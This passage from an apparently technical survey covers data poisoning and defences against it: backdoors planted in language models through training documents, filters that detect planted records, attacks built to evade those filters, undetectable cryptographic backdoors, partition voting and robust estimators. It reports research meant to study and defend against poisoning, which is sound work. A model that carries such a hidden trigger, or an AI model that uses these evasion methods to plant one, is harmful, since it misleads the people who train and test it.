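| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The figures are averages over three training runs. They count commands the model wrote, not programs that ran, though an automated check classified 98.5% of a sample as commands that would have worked.

Counting 32 responses makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but 50.9% better reflects the risk each time a user makes such a request, and even that is very high. On ordinary requests without the trigger, the models never produced the command. They also scored about the same as clean models on general tests, so a company that ran only the usual tests would have found nothing wrong.

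The attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker words the planted text. When the documents showed example conversations instead of stating the rule, the success rate over 32 responses fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

### Number or share of records

For most statistics, the share of planted records matters more than the number. In a shop with ten times as many baskets and the same buying habits, 100 planted baskets would raise the confidence of "A implies B" from 30% to only 33%.

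The amount of clean text seems to matter less for backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that varying it made little difference for models of the same size. When they planted a backdoor during the later training of an existing model, the number of planted examples determined success, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere in the genuine text, so no genuine documents offset the planted ones. Similarly, if nobody has ever bought an item, a single planted basket containing it and B would give the rule that buyers of the item also buy B a confidence of 100%, however many baskets the shop had. If this explanation is right, an attacker who chose a common phrase as the trigger would need many more planted documents.

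The number of documents required also seems to depend on the behaviour. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. They tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a string of unusual characters, which was less effective even at 500,000. In one run at each level, the success rate over 32 responses was 20% with 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. The difference between the last two is probably chance. The backdoor therefore still had a slight effect with 2,500 documents, but it was far from reliable, even though Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many for gibberish.

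Hu and colleagues can't separate the effect of the number of planted records from the effect of their share of the data, because all their models trained on the same amount of text. Their results also may not apply to every kind of language model. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that generate text by filling in blanks, ordinary data poisoning still worked poorly when 1% of the data was planted.

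Someone assessing the risk of a backdoor should therefore estimate both η and m, the number of records an attacker could plant. A very large dataset can make η tiny without making the attack harder.

### Anonymising the data first

None of the experiments above used anonymised data. There appear to be no published tests of whether generalising a table, as k-anonymity requires, makes planted records more or less harmful to a model trained on it. The closest evidence comes from *k-Anonymity in Practice* (Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues, 2021), which used clean data and found that classifiers generally became less accurate as k rose. The size of the drop depended heavily on the dataset and the anonymisation method.

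Simple arithmetic suggests that generalisation can weaken an attack on a small group. Suppose a hospital has treated 40 male lawyers aged 38, and four of them (10%) returned within a month. An attacker plants 40 false records of such patients, all marked as returning within a month. In the raw data, 44 of the 80 records show a return, so a model that predicts the most common outcome will predict that these lawyers return.

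If the hospital first generalises the 40 planted records to "Professional, male, 35–39", they join a class of 400 genuine patients. If 10% of the genuine patients returned, as before, then 80 of the 440 records show a return, or 18%, and the prediction doesn't change. The attacker would need more than 320 planted records to change it. But the estimated return rate is now nearly twice the true rate for 400 people, instead of more than five times the true rate for 40.

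Generalisation also makes the planted records harder to find. In the raw data, the number of 38-year-old male lawyers has doubled, but the generalised class that contains them has grown by only 10%. Generalisation can also hide impossible details. A record of a 16-year-old lawyer must be a mistake or a fake, but it looks normal once it is generalised to "Professional, 15–29".

The type of attack probably matters too. Replacing exact values with bands would remove the small adjustments that made the planted picture of a digit so damaging. It would do much less against false outcomes, because a k-anonymous release usually leaves the sensitive attribute unchanged. A test on photographs of faces by Jagielski and colleagues provides some indirect evidence for this. They chose their target groups by race and broad age band, and wrong labels still lowered accuracy by an average of 19 points for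 the five worst-affected groups, although the model used the full photographs.

Grouping ages into bands sometimes has the same effect on mined results as planting records. If the hospital releases the six ages from the clustering example in ten-year bands, and the analyst uses the middle of each band, the ages become 25, 25, 35, 45, 45 and 55. No gap is larger than ten years, so the two clusters merge.

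A data holder can find out which effects matter for a particular release by running the analysis on four versions of the data and testing each on the same trusted records:

| | Without planted records | With planted records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Baseline | Damage from planting alone |
| Anonymised | Damage from anonymising alone | Damage from both |

If planted records reduce accuracy less in the anonymised data than in the raw data, anonymising has weakened the attack. The holder should add the planted records before anonymising, because a few outliers can change the bands for everyone else.

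## Finding and removing planted records

A data holder who plants records to test an analysis can remove them afterwards because it has a list of them. The holder has no such list for an attacker's records, so it has to find them from traces in the data. Every method of doing this assumes something about what those traces look like.

### Most flagged records are genuine

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, of which 1% are planted (η = 1%). A detector catches 95% of planted records and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It flags 95 of the 100 planted records and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so 84% of the 590 flagged records are genuine.

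Deleting all 590 flagged records would lower η to about 0.05%. This might be worthwhile if the 495 genuine records among them were a random selection, but detectors tend to flag unusual people, such as patients with rare diseases, and skewed data produce even more false alarms. It is usually better to check flagged records than to delete them automatically, and phoning 590 patients is far less work than phoning 10,000. A second detector with the same error rates would also help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, since only about 90 planted and 25 genuine records would be flagged by both.

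Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching the last few planted records. If a detector caught all 100, 83% of the records it flagged would still be genuine. If it caught 95 but wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine records, that share would fall to 51%.

### Checking where records came from

The simplest checks look for records that share an internet address, a device or a phone number, or that are copies of one another. They work only if the attacker reused something. If Doug's four invented fellow lawyers all registered with the same phone number, a search would find them. A search for exact copies is easier to evade, because the attacker can change one digit in each copy.

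Other checks test whether a real, attentive person is behind a record. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three of these checks for Pew Research Center, aiming to remove people who answer carelessly or falsely to collect rewards. The data came from 11,114 US adults who took an online survey in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election.

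Four trap questions were about things that almost nobody has done. Of the respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Another 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker. A total of 1,963 people (18%) said yes to at least one question.

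CloudResearch's Sentry, a commercial prescreening system, flagged 5,369 people (48%) based on a few questions before the survey and checks of each person's device, location and browser. Of those flagged, 70% had given a poor written answer, 47% tended to say yes to everything, and 10% had a duplicate IP address.

The strictest check removed anyone who could not be matched to a commercial file of registered voters. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and 73% of those matched a voter. The check left 3,977 respondents and removed 7,137 (64%).

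Nobody knew which respondents were bogus, so Mercer measured three signs of bad data before and after each check. One was the order effect, which is how much more often people choose an answer when it comes first in the list.

| Check | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Poor written answers | Average order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
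| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 9 points |

Matching respondents to voter records made the data worse because it mostly removed good respondents. Among those who declined to give their details, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Honest people had ordinary reasons to fail the check, such as a concern for privacy or not being registered to vote. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, though the details were perhaps not their own.

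It is partly circular to credit the trap questions with removing people who say yes to everything, since people fail them by saying yes. But the trap questions also did slightly better than prescreening on the order effect, while removing far fewer people. Many of the extra people prescreening removed were probably genuine.

Screening out bogus respondents made the estimate of the vote less accurate. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and two points too low for Trump. Harris led by three points after screening with trap questions, six after prescreening and seven after matching. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, and bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had offset this. Many bogus respondents may simply name the winner rather than favour Republicans, since in an earlier Pew study about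 the 2020 election, people who said yes to everything claimed by large margins to have voted for Joe Biden. A holder who removes planted records may therefore need to correct the remaining sample too.

These checks would be less effective against a capable attacker. Westwood's AI respondent passed 99.8% of attention checks, and an attacker could get real names and addresses by buying a voter list, as Sweeney did for twenty dollars.

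### Removing records far from the rest

A planted record with a plausible origin may still be detectable from its values. Distance-based filters find the centre of the data, or of each class, and remove the records farthest from it. They depend on planted records being unusual and on the attacker not having moved the centre.

Suppose five patients stayed 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days, and a filter removes any stay more than 10 days from the mean. If the holder knows from trusted records that the mean is 4, the filter removes any stay over 14 days. But if the holder calculates the mean from the data, a planted stay of 56 days raises it to 12.7, and the filter removes both the planted stay and the genuine 2-day stay. If an attacker instead planted two stays of 18 days, the mean would rise to 8, and both would pass because they are exactly 10 days from it.

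Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this difference on pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s. The attacker could add planted pictures equal in number to 30% of the genuine ones (an η of 23%). When the filter used the true centre of each class, none of their attacks raised the error rate above 4%, and they calculated that no attack could raise it above about 7%. When the filter used centres calculated from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error rate to 40%. The filter with calculated centres also worked well when the planted pictures were at most 5% of the genuine ones.

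A trusted sample can therefore be very useful even if it is only large enough to estimate a few averages, but it isn't always sufficient. On a collection of film reviews, planted records equal to 3% of the genuine ones raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter used the true centres. Each review is stored as a list of counts for about 90,000 words, most of which have little to do with whether the review is positive, so an attacker can change a great deal in a planted record without moving it far from the centre.

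Outlier detectors can also miss planted rows in tables of personal data. In a *CatBack* (2025) test, isolation forest, a common detector, found none of 520 planted rows, and DBSCAN, which looks for rows outside any dense cluster, found 94 of them.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two measured distance from the class centres. The other three flagged records that were far from their nearest neighbours, that a model fitted badly, or that didn't follow the main patterns in the data. The designers of existing attacks had mostly ignored filters, and the attacks all failed against these five.

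Koh and his co-authors then designed attacks to pass all five. One technique was to put the planted records close together. A filter that measures the distance to a record's fifth-nearest neighbour won't catch six almost identical records, because each has five neighbours right beside it. A model is also more likely to fit records that are bunched together, so they no longer stand out as a bad fit. The attacker loses little by doing this. For two common types of classifier, the researchers proved that if any set of planted records can produce a particular model, so can a set with only two distinct records, one in each class, as long as the filter's limits stay fixed.

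Bunching planted records together doesn't get them past filters that measure distance from a centre, so the attacks also searched for the most damaging records within the permitted distance. Planted records equal to 3% of the genuine ones raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and the error rate on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

The attacker in these tests knew the genuine training data, the test data and how the model was trained, which few real attackers would. The planted texts were lists of word counts and might have looked like nonsense to a human reader. But a filter that catches only attacks not designed to evade it offers little assurance. *TraceGuard* (2026) notes that later attacks have repeatedly reduced the differences that filters rely on without becoming less effective.

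### Measuring what a record does to the model

The holder can judge a record by its effect on a model instead of its appearance. One method, often called reject on negative impact, trains a model with and without the record and compares the errors on trusted records set aside for testing. In the earlier example of drug doses, the planted patient with a score of 3 and a dose of 0 raised the mean squared error from 0 to 0.71. Removing that patient brings the error back to 0, while removing any of the three genuine patients increases it further.

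Testing records by removing them one at a time assumes that each planted record does noticeable harm on its own. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of the three most similar patients, and an attacker plants five copies of a mislabelled record. Removing one copy leaves four, so no prediction changes and every copy passes the test. Removing all the records from one supplier or device at a time would be better. The trusted records used to check predictions must also include cases that the attack affects. For example, they would not reveal a backdoor unless some of them contained the trigger.

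Retraining a model 10,000 times may cost too much. Influence scores estimate the result from a single model. If z is a training record and t a test record, the effect on the error for t of giving z slightly more weight is proportional to

−∇L(t) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the direction in which the model's error on z rises fastest, and H describes how sharply the total error curves around the fitted model. A large positive value means that z makes the prediction for t worse.

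The estimate is accurate only when removing the record would change the model slightly. In the dosing example, the planted patient lowers θ from 1 to 0.61. The estimate predicts that removing the patient would raise θ to 0.85, but θ would actually return to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives the same warning about any record whose removal would change the model a lot.

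Influence scores need a starting point, such as a prediction that the holder knows to be wrong. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that even with a starting point, plain influence scores fail to identify planted records accurately in deep neural networks, and proposes a modified version. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence scores worked well when a language model's training data contained one type of trigger, but became much less accurate as the number of types grew. Looking for training examples that the model represents similarly to the input being investigated worked better.

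### Spectral signatures

Another method looks for planted records inside a trained network, which turns each record into a list of numbers, its representation, before giving an answer. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that work with computer code. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any planted records.
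2. For each label, collect the representations of the records with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its distance along that direction, and remove those with the highest scores.

If a few pictures labelled "dog" contain a trigger that the network has learned to rely on, the trigger may be the biggest difference between pictures with that label, and the method assumes that it is. The holder also needs an estimate of η to decide how many records to remove.

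In the original experiments, the method often removed every planted picture, but attackers soon found ways around it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes planted pictures with correct labels and no visible trigger. The method flagged 135 of the roughly 800 pictures in a class that included 100 planted ones, but in most tests it caught none of the planted ones. Choosing 135 pictures at random would have caught more than a dozen.

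Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found a weakness in step 1, because a network trained on poisoned data has already learned to treat the planted records as normal. In the attack they studied, which changes only labels, mislabelling 1,500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of truck pictures with a trigger as deer. To find mislabelled pictures, they checked whether each label agreed with the labels of the most similar pictures. In a version of the attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, the check had an AUC of 0.55 when similarity was measured with the poisoned network's representations, little better than guessing, and 0.97 with those of a public network that had never seen the labels.

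They also measured how much genuine data each method deletes. SPECTRE, a more robust form of spectral signatures, stopped the truck attack but deleted 20% of every class, or 10,000 pictures, at least 85% of which had correct labels. A method that used the public network's representations deleted only 6% and achieved better accuracy and security. But on three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack's success remained. This method was also the first to fail when the attacker knew about the defence.

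A high detection score didn't always mean a safer model. On two of the four pairs of classes, a rival method ranked the planted pictures better but left the attack more than twice as successful after retraining. A data holder choosing between filters should therefore run each one on a copy of the data with known planted records, then retrain a model on what it keeps.

### Twenty-two verified pictures

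A trusted sample can include confirmed planted records as well as clean ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 22 verified pictures from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two planted ones. Their program compares every other picture with these 22 and removes those that look more like the planted pictures than the clean ones. It compares them using a network trained on different pictures, which avoids the problem that Dey and Islam found.

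The planted pictures had correct labels and small changes that made a network misclassify one chosen target. They made up 500 of the 50,000 pictures, so η was 1%. The table shows average results for one of the attacks over 20 trials.

| Filter | Planted pictures found | Total pictures removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
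| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |

SAGE caught 96% of the planted pictures and removed only 0.8% of the genuine ones, but 46% of what it removed was genuine. EPIC removed 40% of the data but found fewer planted pictures than a random selection of that size would have. Deep k-NN found only 39 planted pictures, yet that nearly stopped the attack, which is more evidence that the number of planted records a filter catches is a poor measure of safety.

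SAGE was less successful elsewhere. On a dataset with 200 classes it found only about half of the planted pictures, and four backdoor attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time after it was used. The clean examples also had to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 genuine pictures instead of about 200.

Finding even two planted pictures to start with may be hard. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of planted pictures of this kind. One filter relies on 100 supposedly clean examples, and a single planted picture among them made it perform worse than guessing. Hospital data may be easier to verify, because staff can phone a patient or look up a bill.

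### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a model can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To get a loan approved, the company changes the last few digits of an application so that they form a valid signature. Without the key, the bank can't find an application that triggers the backdoor, however many it tries.

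This proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that the bank can only query the model. Someone who inspected the model's code might find the signature check. For certain simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the full model and its training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. Finding the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

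These results are about a dishonest trainer, not someone who plants records in an honest trainer's data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning alone could produce an undetectable backdoor, because of defences such as spectral signatures. A hospital that trains its own model with its own random numbers avoids the attack they describe.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can hide through labels alone. Suppose an attacker labels examples according to a secret rule, and training on them makes the model follow that rule. Anyone else with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggers or not, could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked reliably and resisted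 reconstruction.

The defender still has to get those examples, which could be very difficult if triggers are rare. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the planted records. It is about reconstructing the secret rule, not about noticing that a backdoor exists.

### Voting among models trained on separate records

A data holder can limit the damage from planted records without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each planted record goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

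Suppose 100 models vote on whether a patient will return, and the result is 70 to 30. If 19 planted records each switch a vote, the result is still 51 to 49. A twentieth would produce a tie, which might go either way. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up b, the prediction withstands

(a − b)/2

planted records, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, b counts as one vote higher, which gives 19 in this example. Altering an existing record can affect two parts, because it removes a record from one and may add the new version to another. The same vote therefore withstands only nine altered records.

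Which part a record goes into must depend only on the record itself. If the holder assigned records to parts in turn, one extra record at the top of the file would shift all the others and could change every model.

The guarantee reduces accuracy because each model learns from so little data. The last column below shows how many records could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing a correct answer for at least half of the test pictures.

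| Data | Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Records withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Nine planted pictures in CIFAR-10 correspond to an η of only 0.02%. The method also lowers accuracy considerably, since the undefended networks in the SAGE experiments were about 95% accurate on the same data. It does much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then train on all the pictures without using most of the labels. With the data split into 1,000 parts, it was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels.

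In the dataset of 10,000 records with 100 planted ones, a prediction would need a lead of at least 200 votes. That requires more than 200 models, each trained on fewer than 50 records on average. Voting is therefore most useful when the dataset is large, the task is easy and few records could have been planted.

Voting also works against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by letting each part of the data contribute to several overlapping training sets. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided the models learn from their data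 as efficiently as possible.

### Cleaning before or after anonymising

Most checks on a record's origin need details that anonymisation removes. Pew's researchers, for example, used names, addresses and IP addresses, and an analyst with a k-anonymous table has none of these. Looking for duplicates also becomes pointless, because k-anonymity works by making records look alike.

Cleaning the data after anonymisation can break the privacy guarantee as well. If k is five and an analyst asks the hospital to withdraw a suspicious record from a class of five, the new release has a class of four. Removing the record before anonymisation lets the hospital form its classes from the records that remain. It also stops invented patients from counting towards k.

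Under differential privacy, a filter fitted to the data causes the same kind of problem as a clipping ceiling taken from the data, because one record can affect what happens to others. In the hospital-stay example, adding the 56-day stay made the filter remove the 2-day patient. The calculation of ε must therefore also cover the filter, unless the filter is a fixed rule, such as dropping any stay over 365 days. Under local differential privacy, the hospital can check only the randomised reports.

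Cleaning the data before anonymising it means somebody must work with identifiable records, and the hospital may not know which errors matter to the analyst. The hospital could give each released row a random number and keep a private list linking the numbers to the original records. An analyst who finds a suspicious group of rows could then send their numbers back for checking. The hospital would have to guard the list, since anyone who obtained it could identify the patients.

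An analyst who can't get this help can still use voting and outlier filters. Voting needs no identities, but identical generalised rows all go into the same part, which can make the parts uneven. Outlier filters have less detail to work with. The hospital can make the analyst's job easier by publishing its cleaning rules and how many records each one removed. If a check flagged 590 of 10,000 records, and the hospital knows the check catches 95% of planted records and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, the formula for correcting survey failure rates gives an η of 1% before cleaning.

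## Choosing an estimator that tolerates planted records

An analyst who can't find every planted record can still choose an estimator that limits the damage from the ones that remain. Suppose five hospital stays last 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days. If an attacker changes the longest to 56 days, the mean rises from 4 to 14, but the median stays at 4. Changing more records can still move the median. If the attacker instead changes the 2 and the 3 to 56, the median rises to 6, and if the 4 is changed to 56 as well, it rises to 56.

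### Influence, maximum bias and breakdown point

The influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced, measures the effect of a very small share of planted records that all have the same value x. If T is the estimator, D the genuine distribution and Eₓ a distribution with every record at x, the influence of x is the limit, as η approaches 0, of

[T((1 − η)D + ηEₓ) − T(D)]/η.

For small η, the estimate moves by roughly η times the influence. The table shows the influence of three planted values when the genuine data follow a normal curve. Both the planted values and their influence are in standard deviations. The 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of records and averages the rest.

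| Estimator | Planted 0.5 above the centre | Planted 2 above | Planted 10 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 0.63 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A planted record's influence on the mean equals its distance from the centre, so it has no limit. Its influence on the median depends only on which side of the centre it falls. Planted records near the centre therefore move the median more than the mean. The median is better only when the attacker can plant values more than about 1.25 standard deviations from the centre, which she usually can.

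Maximum bias is the furthest that a given η can push the estimate, whatever values the attacker chooses. For the median, her best choice is to put every planted record far above the genuine ones. Half of all the records must lie below the new median m, and those are all genuine, so

(1 − η)Φ(m) = 1/2,

where Φ(m) is the share of a normal distribution below m. This gives m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))), which is 0.14 standard deviations at η = 10%.

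| η | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 5% | No limit | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| 10% | No limit | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 20% | No limit | No limit | 0.32 |
| 40% | No limit | No limit | 0.97 |

Planted records can move an estimate arbitrarily far once there are enough of them to reach the estimator's breakdown point. This is a single record for the mean, just over 10% of records for the 10% trimmed mean, and 50% for the median.

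These figures assume that the attacker can only add records. If she can replace genuine ones, she will replace low values with high ones, and the median moves to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + η). At η = 10%, this is 0.25, nearly twice as far as when she can only add records.

Robust estimators use clean data less efficiently. With normally distributed data and no planted records, the median needs about 57% more records than the mean to reach the same random error, while the 10% trimmed mean needs only 6% more. With 500 records and η = 1%, the trimmed mean is slightly better than the median because its smaller random error outweighs its larger bias. With 10,000 records and the same η, the median is slightly better. At η = 5%, the median is better at both sample sizes.

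The share trimmed from each end should exceed the highest plausible η. If η is estimated at 0 to 7%, as in the survey, trimming 10% from each end leaves some margin. Trimming would not help with the survey itself, because it asked which of two candidates people prefer. Each false answer already adds at most one to a candidate's count, and a median would show only which candidate is ahead.

### Why more records don't reduce the bias

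Suppose hospitals A and B each have 900 genuine patients. Lengths of stay at A follow a normal curve, and those at B follow the same curve shifted 0.28 standard deviations to the right. B then has about 100 more patients than A in the upper part of the range and about 100 fewer in the lower part.

An attacker at A plants the 100 high values that A lacks, and an attacker at B plants the 100 low values that B lacks. Both files then have 1,000 records with the same distribution, so an analyst has to give the same answer for both. That answer is off by at least 0.14 standard deviations for one of them. The minimum error is the same in a larger file with the same share of planted records, such as nine million genuine patients and one million planted ones.

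The 0.14 is also the median's maximum bias, so no other estimator can guarantee a smaller one for normal data at this η.

### Four hundred attributes at once

If a table has d attributes, the analyst could take the median of each separately, but the same planted records can shift all the medians at once. With independent attributes and η = 10%, every median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations, which gives a combined Euclidean error of 0.14√d, or 2.8 for 400 attributes.

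Whether this matters depends on the analysis. Someone who publishes 400 separate averages can consider each error of 0.14 separately. But a risk score that adds up all 400 attributes would be off by 2.8 of its own standard deviations, enough to make a typical patient look like an extreme case.

Removing distant records doesn't solve the problem, because planted records can be as close to the centre as genuine ones. A genuine patient with 400 independent attributes is typically about √400 = 20 standard deviations from the centre, since small differences in many attributes add up. A planted patient who is one standard deviation above average in every attribute is also 20 away. If 10% of the records look like this, they shift each attribute's mean by 0.1 standard deviations, for a combined error of 2 across all 400 attributes, and each median by 0.14.

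The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, can also have an error that grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The Tukey median avoids this because it accounts for every direction in the data, but the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with d. For decades, analysts had no method that was both fast and accurate in many dimensions.

### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

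Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a way to get both. Their filter is easiest to describe for normal data that the analyst has rescaled so that the genuine records have a variance of 1 in every direction:

1. Remove any record that is obviously too far from the others.
2. Calculate the mean of the remaining records and the direction in which they vary most.
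3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record is from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more records than a normal curve allows, and remove them.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the example with 400 attributes, the planted patients are all displaced in the same direction, in which every attribute rises together. They are 20 standard deviations from the true centre in that direction, and they raise the variance along it from 1 to about 37. They also move the mean by 2 standard deviations, so they are 18 from the new mean, while most genuine patients are within about 4. One pass removes the planted patients and almost nobody else.

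To move the mean by Δ, a share η of the records must lie about Δ/η away from it on average, which adds about Δ²/η to the variance. An attacker can avoid step 4 by placing her records only 1.5 standard deviations out along one direction. The filter may accept the resulting variance of about 1.10 as normal, but the mean moves by only 0.15. If she instead scatters her records in random directions, the filter may miss them, but their effects mostly cancel.

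The filter can therefore miss some planted records, as long as it removes more planted records than genuine ones. The proof shows that it does so at each pass if the genuine data are close enough to normal. The spectral signatures method for finding backdoors also uses the direction of greatest variance, but it makes a single pass and has no test for when to stop.

Some versions reduce the weight of suspicious records instead of removing them. Others remove each record with a probability that depends on how much of an outlier it is, which works under weaker assumptions about the genuine data. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, reweighting tends to be slower in practice, while random removal usually finishes after a few passes.

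The variance of a dataset is rarely known in every direction, so the analyst may have to estimate it robustly first. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this by subtracting records in pairs, which cancels the unknown mean, and applying a more complicated filter to the differences. One planted record corrupts a whole pair, so an η of 10% among the records becomes about 19% among the pairs.

The filter also needs a value for η. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that when this value is unknown, the analyst can run the filter with a series of values and use further records to choose among the results. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) presents an algorithm that doesn't take η as an input.

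### Error rates and the best possible

The next table compares the filter's error with the smallest error any method could guarantee. It leaves out constant factors, and the last column also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Genuine data | Filter's error | Smallest possible error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | η√ln(1/η) | η | d/η² |
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | η√ln(1/η) | η√ln(1/η) | d/η² |
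| Standard deviation of at most σ in every direction | σ√η | σ√η | d/η |

(Covariance describes how much the attributes vary and how they vary together.)

None of the errors depends on d. At η = 10%, the filter's error is about 0.15 in the first two rows and 0.32σ in the third. At η = 1%, these fall to 0.02 and 0.1σ, so weaker assumptions increase the error by a larger factor when few records are planted.

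The gap in the first row probably arises because the estimator has to run fast. If the attacker can replace records, no statistical query algorithm, a broad class, can do better than η√ln(1/η) in a reasonable time. If she can only add records, a more elaborate filter achieves an error of order η.

The limit in the third row comes from genuine extreme values. Suppose 1% of patients really have bills 10 standard deviations above everyone else's. They raise the mean by 0.1 standard deviations but contribute only 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, so they are consistent with a bounded variance. An analyst who suspects that η is 1% can't tell whether these patients' records are genuine or planted, so no estimator can be accurate in both cases.

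Estimating the covariance takes far more data than estimating the mean, on the order of d²/η² records. For d = 400 attributes and η = 10%, that is 16 million records rather than 40,000.

### Simulated data and a genetic map of Europe

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) found that a direct implementation of the filter often removed no records in realistic situations. They improved it by adjusting the threshold until the filter removed 0.5 to 1.5 times the expected number of planted records, and by measuring distances from the median along the chosen direction.

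They tested the improved filter on simulated normal data with 100 to 400 attributes, up to 400,000 records and an η of 10%. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the genuine records alone. The errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and a method that only removed distant records all grew with the number of attributes. These conditions suited the filter, since the genuine data were exactly normal and the analyst knew η. Other planted records could also have done more damage, because the team tried several kinds but none designed to beat this filter.

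A second test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had reduced this data to two dimensions and found that the result looked like a map of Europe, with people from the same country close together. Adding a small number of false records ruined the map, and the filter largely restored it.

But the filter also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so they looked like outliers in a mostly Western European sample. An analyst who uses the filter should check which groups lose the most records, and shouldn't use the filtered data to study small groups.

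### From robust estimators to private ones

Differential privacy, like robust estimation, limits the effect of individual records. In 2009 Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei pointed out this similarity and suggested building private estimators from robust ones.

The median is hard to release accurately with Laplace noise because changing one record can move it a long way. Suppose hospital stays can last from 0 to 30 days. If three of seven patients stayed 30 days and four stayed 0, the median is 0, but changing one of the zeros to 30 makes it 30. The noise must be large enough for this worst case, so its scale must be 30/ε, even if the real data are nothing like this and the hospital has thousands of patients.

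*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why a robust estimator isn't automatically private. Robustness concerns data from a well-behaved distribution, whereas privacy must hold for every possible table. Privacy must also hide changes to ordinary records, including changes too small to matter for robustness.

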